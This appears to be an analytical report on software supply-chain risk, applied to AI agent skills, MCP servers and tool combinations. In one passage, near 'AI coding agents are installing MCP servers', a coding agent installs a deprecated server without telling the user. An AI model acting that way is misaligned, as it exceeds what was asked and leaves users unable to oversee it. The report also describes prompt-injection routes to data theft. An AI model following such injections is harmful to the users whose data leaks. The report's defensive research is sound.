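Earlier that year, an attacker had used a maintainer's stolen credentials to release a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. Its installation script tried to send files from the developer's computer to a remote server. Zimmermann and colleagues put eslint-scope's reach at more than 100,000 packages, counting those whose developers use the tool, and found that 347 other packages had an even larger reach. The files could contain tokens, which work like passwords for publishing on npm. The attacker could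 have used stolen tokens to take over more packages, so npm cancelled all existing ones.

A worm that security researchers named Shai-Hulud automated that step in September 2025. It ran when a developer installed an infected package. It searched the computer for credentials, and if it found a publishing token, it released infected versions of the developer's other packages. Anyone who installed those could pass it on again. The worm therefore spread from packages to developers through dependencies, and from developers to more packages through publishing rights. A package's reach doesn't account for publishing rights, so Zimmermann and colleagues' separate measure for maintainers is more useful here.

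GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that matched the malware. This ended the first outbreak, but a second version spread through hundreds more packages in November 2025. Blocking a known pattern does little against a rewritten copy, and the stolen credentials remained usable until someone revoked them.

These attacks also show a drawback of npm's faster repairs. A developer who automatically installs the newest version gets fixes sooner, but also gets malicious releases sooner. Google mentions this in its analysis of Log4Shell. How quickly a developer should update depends on whether an old flaw or a new release is more dangerous, which nobody knows in advance.

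### Wide reach and limited harm

In October 2026, two flaws in the programming language PHP were a test of how much harm follows when flawed software is very widely used. PHP runs on about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without an account run code on a server. They were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses, so sites that depended on the faulty code were unusually likely to run it.

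The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the more serious flaw back to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing a different problem. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time. The security team had several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking compatibility or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus, and the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause, and Calif had found a way to run code. The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days later.

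Apache released its Log4j fix only 16 days after the flaw was reported, and most of the delay came afterwards, in the software built on Log4j. With PHP, much of the delay came before the release, partly because changing PHP could break software built on it. After the release, a server's operator could protect every site on the server with a single PHP update. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes some operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix.

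Unlike Apache, the PHP maintainers used an embargo and gave the largest web hosts the fix before releasing it publicly. The secrecy was imperfect. The PHP Foundation reports that the flaws' official identifiers began circulating online on 20 October, and Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. Whittaker still thinks the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins.

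*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) covers a longer period, using sensors that the company places on the internet to observe attackers. By 28 October they had recorded 209,276 attempts and two confirmed successes, both by one attacker against sensors that GreyNoise had left vulnerable. These figures show that the number of attempts is very weak evidence of the number of break-ins. The ratio of successes to attempts is not a success rate for real servers, since many attempts may have gone to sensors that no attack could compromise.

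Harm was low partly because the attack was difficult. The more serious flaw required a request to hit PHP's memory limit at a precise moment. Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected attackers to move much faster. But difficulty was only a partial defence, because researchers at the start-up Tolmo told reporters they had built a working attack in less than a day. Early patching by the large hosts probably also helped, and some break-ins may have gone unnoticed. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

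The response was itself disruptive, as Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. It also continued after October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports another round of fixes on 19 November, including one for an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. In early December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't settle that question, because the patching and shutdowns may have helped prevent them.

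Log4Shell followed a similar course, although it was far easier to exploit. The Cyber Safety Review Board found, somewhat to its surprise, that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It also warned that no authoritative data existed and that many organisations did not record such attacks. The flaw still caused damage, including several ransomware incidents between January and March 2022.

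Attackers leave most software flaws alone. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, or about 1,400 flaws. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The 1.4% is also an average over mostly obscure software, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a flaw in something as common as Log4j or PHP, both of which attackers exploited. Flaws in widely used software are more attractive to attackers, but the harm also depends on how hard the attack is and how quickly the largest users patch.

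### The parallel with prompt injection and its limit

Log4Shell is the closest of these cases to prompt injection because in both, a system acts on a stranger's text as if it were a command. Apache's first proposed change, on 29 November 2021, stopped Log4j from carrying out lookups in messages by default. A logging library can do without that feature, but an agent can't do its job without interpreting the text it reads. An administrator can also check a version number to see whether a server still has the Log4j flaw. Testers can only estimate how often a model follows the injections they try, and an attacker may find wording they didn't think of.

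Agents are easier to repair in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch all the agents that use the model to an improved version at once, without waiting for maintainers at five levels to act in turn. But the improvement only lowers the chance that the model follows an injection, whereas a server with the fixed Log4j is safe from Log4Shell however many times an attacker tries.

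## What agent tools and skills depend on

Making a model more resistant to prompt injection does not protect the other software an agent uses. An MCP server is an ordinary program that uses packages from npm, PyPI or another registry, so a flaw or a malicious release can reach it through its dependencies, as with any other program. The dependencies of skills are harder to trace, because developers write most skills in plain language and seldom list what they need.

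### Three kinds of dependency in a skill

Jia and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dependency for skills: other skills, software packages, and outside services, which include MCP servers and other programs that answer requests over a network. For example, a skill for writing a monthly sales report may tell the agent to follow a second skill for the charts, install a Python package that reads spreadsheets, and get the figures from the company's database through an MCP server. The second skill gives the model more instructions, the package adds code that runs on the user's computer, and the service returns text that someone else may have written.

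A careful reader can find all three, but a conventional dependency scanner will miss most of them. These scanners look for files in a fixed format, such as the one npm packages use to list their dependencies, and the skill format has no equivalent. Agents choose skills by name and description, so more than 99% of skills have both. Only 1.4% have a field that could list dependencies, although 36.6% have at least one dependency. A package named in ordinary prose may be a requirement, an example or part of troubleshooting advice, and only the context shows which.

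References from one skill to another are especially hard to follow. Jia and colleagues found that 58.7% of skills share a name with at least one other skill, and that the contents nearly always differ. An instruction to use a skill called "code-review" could therefore refer to any of several different documents. Only 20.1% of skills have a version number. Users have also complained that people share copies of skills without the original's address or version, which makes it hard to pass on corrections.

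### A dependency graph of 1.43 million skills

To recover these links, Jia and colleagues wrote a program that collects every possible mention of a dependency in a skill and weighs the evidence for each. An installation command is strong evidence. If a package name appears in ordinary prose, the program checks whether a registry has a package with exactly that name and whether the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. If the text mentions another skill, the program looks for a matching repository or file path, since skill names are unreliable. It leaves doubtful mentions out of the graph.

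The program then analyses each skill in the same way and looks up the packages' own dependencies. It keeps a list of the skills it has visited to avoid looping forever when two skills refer to each other. It records services but does not analyse them, so the graph leaves out the packages that an MCP server relies on.

To test the program, two researchers independently labelled the dependencies in 500 skills. They agreed on 1,581 dependencies and had to discuss only 11. The program found 98% of the dependencies in the final list, and 92% of those it reported were correct. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.95. The best of five conventional scanners scored 0.25, and a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, scored 0.52. The program also scored 0.95 on another 100 skills with dependency chains of three to five levels.

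Jia and colleagues chose the 500 test skills so that every kind of dependency would be well represented, which made the sample atypical. The test skills contained about three dependencies each, whereas the program found none in 63% of skills in the full collection. More than 8% of the dependencies it reported in the full collection could be false, because many more skills there have no dependencies to find.

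The table shows what the program found in the 1,434,046 skills.

| Direct dependency | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Outside services | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| Packages | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| Other skills | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

Jia and colleagues point out that recent research has focused on links between skills, which are the least common of the three kinds of dependency. Services are the most common and the most direct concern for prompt injection, since an agent reads what they return. However, the count doesn't show how many services can return text from strangers, because it treats a service that returns exchange rates the same as one that returns emails.

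### How much one skill can bring in

Jia and colleagues measure how much a skill's dependencies expand using amplification, the number of indirect dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. The median is 0.5, far less than in npm, where Decan and colleagues found that the median package with dependencies had two direct ones and 21 in total. But amplification reaches 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th, with a maximum of 979.

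One of that minority is a skill called windows-95-web-designer. Its text mentions only three other skills and no packages. Those three depend on further skills, which depend on packages with dependencies of their own. The complete graph contains 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages and 184 are skills and services. The skill therefore has 1,935 indirect dependencies and three direct ones, an amplification of 645. Jia and colleagues inspected this and similar cases by hand and found that such skills often coordinate a workflow. They rely on a few other skills to do the work, and those skills bring in the remaining dependencies.

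The figure of 1,754 packages is an upper bound on what this skill's instructions can lead an agent to install, like the reach of a package. For a given request, the agent may need only one of the three further skills, or none. The figure matters most for review, because someone who approves the skill after reading its main document will not have seen any of the packages.

Skills fairly often inherit package dependencies from other skills. Of the skills with dependencies, 22.4% have packages only this way. Inherited dependencies make up 71.9% of the cases where a skill relies on an npm package and 73.3% of those for PyPI. The npm package rimraf, which deletes files and folders, is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills and an inherited dependency of another 5,160.

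Skills also refer to each other in loops. Jia and colleagues found at least one loop in the dependency graphs of 30.4% of skills "with dependencies". They must mean dependencies on other skills, because 30.4% of skills with any dependency would be about 160,000, and only 127,891 skills depend on another skill. In one collection, loops connect 140 skills about storing bitcoin, so an agent that starts with any of them could be led to any other. A reviewer has to treat such a cluster as one document, and correcting one skill may require changes to several.

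The links are also very unevenly distributed. The Gini index is 0.925 for links to skills and 0.944 for links to packages, both higher than the 0.87 that Decan and colleagues found for npm in 2017. The index can be high simply because a great many components have only one or two dependents, so these values do not mean that skills already have hubs as critical as npm's. The 20 most used skills receive 14.1% of the links between skills, and the 20 most used packages receive 8.8% of the links to packages.

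Only 8.92% of skills depend on another skill, so even if all of them relied on the same one, it would reach less than a tenth of the collection. The top npm packages reached 20% to 25% of the registry in 2018. Copying may partly explain the difference. When a developer copies another skill's text, the graph shows no link between the two skills, even though an injection in the original would be present in both.

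### Warning signs that skills inherit

Jia and colleagues also searched the graphs for signs of danger. They took some signs from public reports of malicious skills, compromised packages and vulnerable MCP servers, and found others by matching text patterns, such as commands that download a program and run it. The table lists some of these signs and the number of skills that had each one in their dependencies but not in their own text.

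| Sign | Source | Skills affected | Only through dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs downloaded code | Text pattern | 6,097 | 3,888 (63.8%) |
| Dangerous code | Text pattern | 3,342 | 2,621 (78.4%) |
| Prompt injection | Text pattern | 1,413 | 913 (64.6%) |
| Known malicious skill | Public reports | 194 | 26 (13.4%) |
| The npm package axios | Public reports | 3,413 | 3,345 (98.0%) |
| Vulnerable or malicious MCP server | Public reports | 29 | 27 (93.1%) |

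For each of the six types of pattern that Jia and colleagues searched for in skills, between 60% and 78% of the affected skills matched only through their dependencies. A reviewer who reads one skill at a time would miss most of these matches. But matches are rare. The prompt injection pattern affects about one skill in a thousand, even counting inherited matches.

A match can also be harmless. A skill that teaches developers to recognise injections will probably contain examples of them, and many legitimate installers download a program and run it. Jia and colleagues call the matches audit signals rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. They inspected key cases by hand but did not report how often the patterns were wrong. Errors can also spread through dependencies. One skill for managing GitHub repositories matched two of the patterns, and 47 other skills depend on it, directly or indirectly.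 Of those, 44 had the match only through their dependencies, so if the match is harmless, they are false alarms too.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured the error rate of a similar search of the code of 14,353 MCP servers from the official registry. In a hand-checked sample of 294 matches, 56% were correct. The share was 17% for unsafe handling of system commands and 93% for loosely specified dependency versions. Kraishan used different search patterns from Jia and colleagues, so these rates do not carry over to skills, but they show how misleading raw counts can be. Kraishan also looked for hidden instructions in the servers' tool descriptions and found none, though the search could have missed disguised ones.

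The signs from public reports have a firmer basis, but they also need careful interpretation. Attackers once released malicious versions of axios, a popular package for making web requests, but the 3,413 skills are those that rely on any version of it. Jia and colleagues found that the problem was installation commands without a version number, which install whatever release is available at the time. These skills would be exposed to another malicious release while it was online. Indirect dependencies may hide most of the weak evidence in this study, but they hide little of the strongest evidence about skills. For known malicious skills, 87% of the affected skills had the sign in their own text.

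### How applications declare and control servers

A skill can lead an agent to use an MCP server only if the host lets the agent connect to one. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined how 1,723 open-source hosts handle these connections. They searched GitHub and dropped projects with fewer than ten stars. They then developed categories by hand from 50 hosts and used a language model to sort the rest. They checked the model's labels for 30 hosts by hand and found that 96.5% were correct.

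Most hosts (85.2%) store their list of servers in a file, much as package users do, but the file has no standard name. The most common name, mcp.json, appears in only 30.7% of the hosts that use a file. Almost a quarter of all hosts store some or all of the list in a database. A company therefore can't find every server its staff have connected by searching their computers for one file name, as it could for npm packages.

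Hosts are more uniform in how they communicate with servers. In 81.1% of them, the connection is handled by an official software development kit (SDK), a library that implements the protocol. Different programming languages have separate official SDKs, so these hosts do not all share one component. The developers of the remaining 18.9% wrote their own code for the protocol, which avoids any flaws in the SDKs but may contain mistakes that nobody else is looking for.

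Hosts vary most in how much control they give the user. Only 37.2% have a blocking approval step, in which a tool call waits until the user allows it. In 77.2%, users can switch servers or tools on and off in advance, but this control alone doesn't stop the model from calling an enabled tool without the user's approval. Neither control exists in 20.0% of hosts, most of which only keep a log. In nearly two thirds of hosts, then, an injection that the model follows can lead to a tool call without the user's approval.

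The 37.2% is a share of projects, not of tool calls that a person checks. Majeed and colleagues counted each project once, whether it had ten users or a million, and could not include hosts whose code is private. About a fifth of the projects are tools for building and testing AI systems, where approval may matter less. Some hosts that have an approval step, such as 5ire, let users allow a tool permanently. The study therefore shows what developers have built, and the share of tool calls that people check could be higher or lower.

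### Shared libraries and pinned servers

MCP servers written by unrelated people often use the same libraries, such as axios and requests, which fetch data from the web, and zod and pydantic, which check that data has the right form. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that 55.0% of 8,060 servers were written mainly in JavaScript and 38.3% in Python. They call this a monoculture, meaning that so many systems rely on the same thing that one flaw could affect them together. The shared libraries are stronger evidence of a monoculture than the shared languages, because two JavaScript servers may have no packages in common.

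Guo and colleagues found the clearest monoculture among Java servers, which overwhelmingly use the Spring framework. A serious flaw in Spring could affect most of them at once, as the SpringShell flaw affected other Java software in 2022. But there were only 126 Java servers, or 1.6% of the total. Shared libraries can also help, because a fix in pydantic or zod improves many servers, and the libraries' checks reject badly formed input. These checks offer little protection against prompt injection, since an injected instruction can be valid text.

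The SDKs have dependencies too. In September 2025, an attacker used a maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* reports that these packages were indirect dependencies of the official TypeScript SDK, so every server built with it was potentially exposed. Stacklok sells a product for running MCP servers securely, but it also says npm removed the malicious versions quickly, which limited the damage. Only users who installed or rebuilt a server while those versions were available could have received them.

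Pinning often failed to prevent this kind of surprise in tests by the security company Corelight, which Zorz (2026) describes in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. In Corelight's lab, an administrator's computer ran an MCP server pinned to one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP SDK.

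The cause was the launcher, the program that downloads a server and starts it. The configuration fixed the version of the server but not the versions of the packages it depends on. For one server, the project's developers had supplied a lock file, but the launcher did not use it and resolved the packages again from PyPI each time it rebuilt the installation. Credentials stolen from such a machine would be valuable, because its servers connected over 1,600 times in a single week to systems that manage the network, including the firewall. Malicious code in any of the packages would have had the same access.

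Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method would fetch packages from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or build. The sample was not random, so this proportion may not hold for servers in general. The tests do show that a pinned version number is poor evidence that the code has stayed the same.

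Complete pinning did work. Corelight installed five servers once from lock files and started them directly, without the launcher. The installed packages were still identical after 457 starts in two weeks. But frozen packages also miss security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have installed.

A lock file covers only code on the user's own computer, and the official registry records little of what the operator of a remote server changes. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry and found that 51.1% had changed their listed description, packages or address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of these servers had rewritten descriptions, which is usually innocent, but 370 had moved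 their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but users cannot tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover.

This comparison uses the descriptions in the catalogue. The registry does not store the tool descriptions that a model reads, so it has no record of changes to them. Packages have no close parallel to this problem, because their users do not normally pass the documentation to a system that may follow it as instructions.

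### Dependencies that exist only during a task

An ordinary program's calls to a library are written in its code, so anyone can look them up, even if some never run. Majeed and colleagues contrast this with MCP, where the host makes tools available and the model chooses which ones to call during the task. That choice can change with the wording of the request, the model's version or the text that an earlier tool returned. Part of an agent's dependency graph therefore forms only while the agent is working.

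*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email if the user approves. The code shows that these actions are allowed, but not which of them the agents will take. The paper's analysis therefore includes every link that a program permits. In 5,399 agent programs, it found 238 risks in which untrusted input could influence a powerful tool, though many of these may never occur in practice.

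This resembles the gap between declared and used dependencies in Maven, except that a call graph can rule out many paths in ordinary packages because the calls are fixed. An agent might call any connected tool next, and its author can't rule that out by reading the code.

Agents can also acquire dependencies that nobody declared. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI travel agent that searches for hotels in Berlin, reads on a blog that a discount is available through a certain service, and downloads a software library that the blog recommends. The developers could not have listed the blog, the service or the library when they released the agent. Yang and colleagues count all three as dependencies and conclude that nobody can make a complete list of what an agent depends on.

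Counting web pages as dependencies makes the idea less useful for measurement, since every agent with web search would depend on the whole web. A library that the agent installs does belong in the graph, even though it was not there when the task began, because it stays on the computer, runs with the user's permissions and has dependencies of its own. The contrast with traditional software is also less sharp than Yang and colleagues suggest when they describe traditional dependencies as fixed and checked before release. Ordinary launchers can also change a program's packages without anyone deciding to, as Corelight's pinned server shows.

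Coding agents already add undeclared dependencies. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research by the security firm Glow. In one case, a developer asked for an MCP server for GitHub. GitHub maintains one itself, but the agent installed an old example server from Anthropic whose developers had stopped issuing security fixes. In 98% of the sessions Glow studied, the agent had apparently recalled the name of an abandoned server from the model's training data. Glow looked only at sessions where an agent had installed or suggested such a server, so its figures do not show how often agents do this.

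The agent starts these servers directly through a launcher, so they do not appear in any dependency file, and scanners that read those files will not find them. Some have serious flaws that nobody will fix, including one that could let an injection run commands on the user's computer, although Glow had seen no attacks that used it. A warning in the registry may not be enough to keep an agent from installing such a server. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

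The package measures therefore apply only partly to agents. An ordinary program rarely uses a package that neither it nor its dependencies declared, so reach at least gives an upper bound. But a graph of an agent's declared dependencies can include tools that the model never calls and omit servers and packages that the agent adds during a task.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of record to narrow this gap. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a lock file that makes skill installations reproducible and reveals tampering. A security team could use it to check which skills and versions are installed before a task begins. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate record for each run, showing which skills were available to the agent and which it selected and activated, so the team could find out after an incident which skills had been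 involved. A lock file alone would not stop an agent from adding a new server during a task. The host would also have to refuse servers that the user had not approved.

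## How combining harmless tools opens new routes

A host that refuses unapproved servers still leaves the user to judge whether the approved ones are safe together. Suppose a user approves a tool that searches the web, another that reads files on their computer and another that sends email. Each works as described, so a reviewer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. But a web page could contain an injected instruction to email a private file to a stranger, and the agent has every tool it needs to comply. The tools form a route, meaning a set of connected tools that together could carry an injection from outside content to a harmful result.

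### The three capabilities behind data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the three capabilities that make up this kind of route: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The theft fails if any one of them is missing. An agent that reads web pages and private files but can't send anything may give its user a misleading answer, but it can't leak the files. An agent that reads files and sends email but never sees untrusted content has no injection to follow. An agent that reads web pages and sends email but has no access to private data could send spam, but it has little to leak beyond the conversation.

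The model doesn't cover injections that arrive in a tool's description, which can reach an agent connected to a malicious server even if the agent reads no outside content. It also covers only theft. An attacker can misuse an agent that reads outside content and has a tool for deleting files or making payments, even if the agent has no private data and no channel back to the attacker. Willison had already described this combination in April 2025 as a danger separate from the three-way mix.

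Routes are also harder to repair than a flaw like Log4Shell, because there is no faulty component for a maintainer to fix. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this weakness since April 2023, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the path by which data could leave. But a vendor can't do that when users combine tools from different sources, as MCP encourages, because it doesn't control all the tools.

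Sometimes a single server provides all the tools an attack needs. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that anyone can post on a public project, read the user's private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that could leak that code.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025) published toxic flow analysis, a method for finding such routes before an attacker does. An analyst or a program draws a graph of the sequences in which an agent could call its tools. Each tool gets labels for how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The program then finds and scores sequences that would break security, such as one that reads untrusted text, then accesses private data, then sends data out. The program can also use records of what agents did in operation. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden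 Risk of AI-Native Systems* calls the risk emergent because it usually comes from how data moves through many components rather than from one wrong setting.

Invariant Labs argues that a proper assessment has to consider every possible combination of tools, since an agent may use any of them. The number of combinations doubles with each added tool, reaching roughly 1.1 trillion for an agent with 40 tools, about what five typical servers provide. However, an assessor can find out whether the agent has the three capabilities by labeling the 40 tools and seeing whether all three labels appear, without checking each combination.

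Labeling the tools is the harder part. A tool that appears only to read web pages can also send data out, because its requests to websites can contain data. Willison considers the ways to send data out almost limitless, and his examples include loading an image and showing the user a link to click. An analyst who labels only email and messaging tools as exits will therefore miss many routes, but labeling every tool with a network connection will raise many false alarms.

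Snyk, a security company that now owns Invariant Labs, sells products in this area. Its *Agent Scan* checks the agents, servers and skills on a computer for toxic flows and other weaknesses. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks still regarded toxic flow analysis as a primary technique for examining agent systems (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2026).

### A census of 12,230 tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Server*, counted how many public tools have each of the three capabilities. They collected 1,360 servers from two catalogues and a list on GitHub. They used a language model to suggest labels based on the tools' descriptions, and checked the labels by hand. They then had a real host, Cursor, call the labelled tools, and confirmed a capability only if the tool showed it in use.

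| Capability | Tools | Servers | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside content | 487 | 128 | 9.4% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 | 11.4% |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 | 27.2% |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 0.15% |

Only 8.7% of the tools had any of the capabilities, and 98% of those had exactly one. The share of servers with at least one is higher because the average server has nine tools. Someone who rejected only the servers that could complete a theft by themselves would reject just two of the 1,360.

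A server's capabilities depend largely on its purpose. Among servers for communication and email, 37.0% could send data out. Access to private data was most common among servers for software development and testing (29.1%). Access to outside content was most common among social media servers (27.8%), followed by servers for finding information (23.7%).

These counts are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues included only servers that start with npx or uvx, two common launchers. About 30% of the servers required hard-to-get accounts with outside services, and several did not run reliably. The researchers also seem to have applied the labels strictly. An email server that can both read and send arguably has all three capabilities, because an inbox contains strangers' messages as well as private ones. Yet the census includes 54 communication and email servers, and only two servers of any kind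 were counted as having all three.

Some labels also look wrong. A server for the discussion site Hacker News is listed with nine sending tools and none that read outside content, although the accompanying text says it has many tools for reading.

The census is also more than a year old. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 public tools into those that perceive, reason and act, and used downloads to estimate how much people use them. The share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Many action tools only edit files, so the share that can send data out may not have grown as much. But a tool that controls a browser can both read strangers' text and submit forms, and a new census would probably find more of these tools.

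### The chance that random servers complete a route

With these counts, one can calculate how likely it is that a number of servers drawn at random have all three capabilities between them. Of the 1,360 servers, 1,233 can't read outside content, 1,204 can't read private data and 1,264 can't send data out. There are 1,081 that can do neither kind of reading, 1,141 that can neither read outside content nor send, and 1,113 that can neither read private data nor send. Finally, 992 have none of the capabilities. (Zhao and colleagues' totals differ from the sums of their own groups by one or two servers. The numbers here come from the groups.)

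If a user picks *k* servers at random, the chance that none of them can send data out is (1,264/1,360)^*k*. The chances for the two reading capabilities work the same way. Subtracting all three from 1 removes some selections more than once, because a selection may lack two capabilities. The formula therefore adds those back, and then corrects for selections that lack all three. This method is called inclusion and exclusion:

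*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1,233^*k* + 1,204^*k* + 1,264^*k* − 1,081^*k* − 1,141^*k* − 1,113^*k* + 992^*k*) / 1,360^*k*

With one server, the chance of having a complete route is 0.15%, since two of the 1,360 servers have all the capabilities. The chance rises to 4.4% with five servers, 21.4% with ten, 59.7% with twenty and 92.0% with forty. With five servers, the chance of having at least one of the capabilities is already 79%, so most such users would have part of a route, but very few would have all of it.

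As servers are added, the chance of a route rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The second server adds 0.24 percentage points, the twelfth adds 4.2 (the largest gain), and the forty-first adds 0.6. The rise speeds up early on because a route usually needs three different servers, and the number of possible trios grows much faster than the number of servers. Five servers contain 10 trios, ten contain 120 and twenty contain 1,140. The rise slows later because most selections already have all three capabilities, and a new server usually repeats one of them. Sending is the rarest capability, so it is the one most often missing. With twenty servers, the chance that none can send is 23%, compared with 14% for reading outside content and 9% for reading private data.

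The number of routes keeps growing even after the chance of having at least one levels off. On average, ten random servers contain about 0.5 trios in which one server reads outside content, another reads private data and the third sends data out. Twenty servers contain about 5 such trios, and forty contain about 45. Disconnecting one of forty servers therefore probably doesn't remove the danger, unless it was the only server with one of the three capabilities.

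A server's risk also depends on what else the agent is connected to. Adding an email server to an agent that already reads web pages and private files completes a route for an attacker to steal those files, while adding a second search engine gives the attacker another way in but no new data to steal. A registry can't give either server a meaningful safety rating without knowing what else the user has connected. Package networks differ because a flawed package has the same flaw whatever else people install.

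### An earlier estimate with two ingredients

The best-known figures on combinations are much higher. Yosef, a co-founder of the security company Pynt, reports in *Quantifying MCP Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* a high-risk combination in 9% of cases with one server, 52% with three and 92% with ten. The study examined popular servers, checking whether each one exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code or reading files, and whether it took input from an untrusted source.

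VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* gives the underlying shares. Sensitive capabilities were present in 72% of servers and untrusted input in 13%, with both in 9%. For random draws, the corresponding formula is

1 − 0.28^*k* − 0.87^*k* + 0.24^*k*

This gives 9% for one server, as it should, but 33% for three and 75% for ten. Even if every server had a sensitive capability, ten random servers would have only a 75% chance of including one with untrusted input. So the 92% figure can't come from random draws with these shares. Pynt may have modelled the combinations differently. Either way, the figure describes how often a risky combination is present. In its headline, VentureBeat presents it as a probability of exploitation, which would also depend on the model and on whether an attacker tries.

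Pynt's curve also lacks the slow start seen in the census calculation. *MCP Poses Security Risks* puts the chance at 36% for two servers and describes a rapid rise that then flattens. We would expect this shape when a route needs only two capabilities and nearly three quarters of servers have one of them. Completing the route then depends mostly on adding a server with untrusted input, and each new server is less likely than the last to be the one that completes it. The census calculation starts slowly because all three of its capabilities are rare. How quickly exposure grows with the first few servers therefore depends heavily on how broadly the analyst defines a dangerous capability.

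### Chosen servers and built-in tools

Some servers are far more popular than others. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* found that the top 10 of 2,874 servers had 45.7% of the stars that GitHub users give to projects they like. Popular servers tend to solve common problems, such as browsing the web, querying databases and working with GitHub. If a few popular servers complete a route together, many users will have that same route, regardless of how common such routes are across the whole catalogue. Zhao and colleagues found that 82 of the servers with a risky capability, or 22%, had at least 100 stars.

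Users also choose tools that complement each other. Suppose someone picks at random one server for finding information, one for software development and one for email. The chance that the first supplies outside content, the second private data and the third a way to send data is 23.7% × 29.1% × 37.0%, or 2.6%. For three servers drawn at random from the whole census, the chance of getting all three capabilities is 1.1%, even if it doesn't matter which server supplies which. Useful sets of tools are therefore more likely than random ones to contain a route, largely because they combine different capabilities.

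Built-in tools change the result far more, because many hosts can read web pages and files before the user connects any server. Those hosts lack only the ability to send data out. The table compares this case with the original calculation and with another variation in which every server that reads outside content can also send data out through its requests.

| Random servers | Servers supply all three | Reading servers can also send | Host already reads web pages and files |
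|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 16.1% | 30.7% |
| 10 | 21.4% | 43.0% | 51.9% |
| 20 | 59.7% | 78.2% | 76.9% |

The middle variation is an upper limit, since many reading tools connect to one fixed service and can't reach an address an attacker chooses. But if a host has both file access and a web tool that can contact any address, the chance of a route is 100% even with no servers. Adding servers then doesn't affect whether a route exists, though it can make the route easier to use or more damaging.

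### What real configurations contain

Most developers have few servers. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, and that the top 1% of those ran 13 or more. The chance of a complete route is 34% with 13 random servers, and at most 30% for the other 99%. If real setups resembled these random draws, most developers would have no complete route. The sample includes early users of a Snyk product, who may have more servers than most developers.

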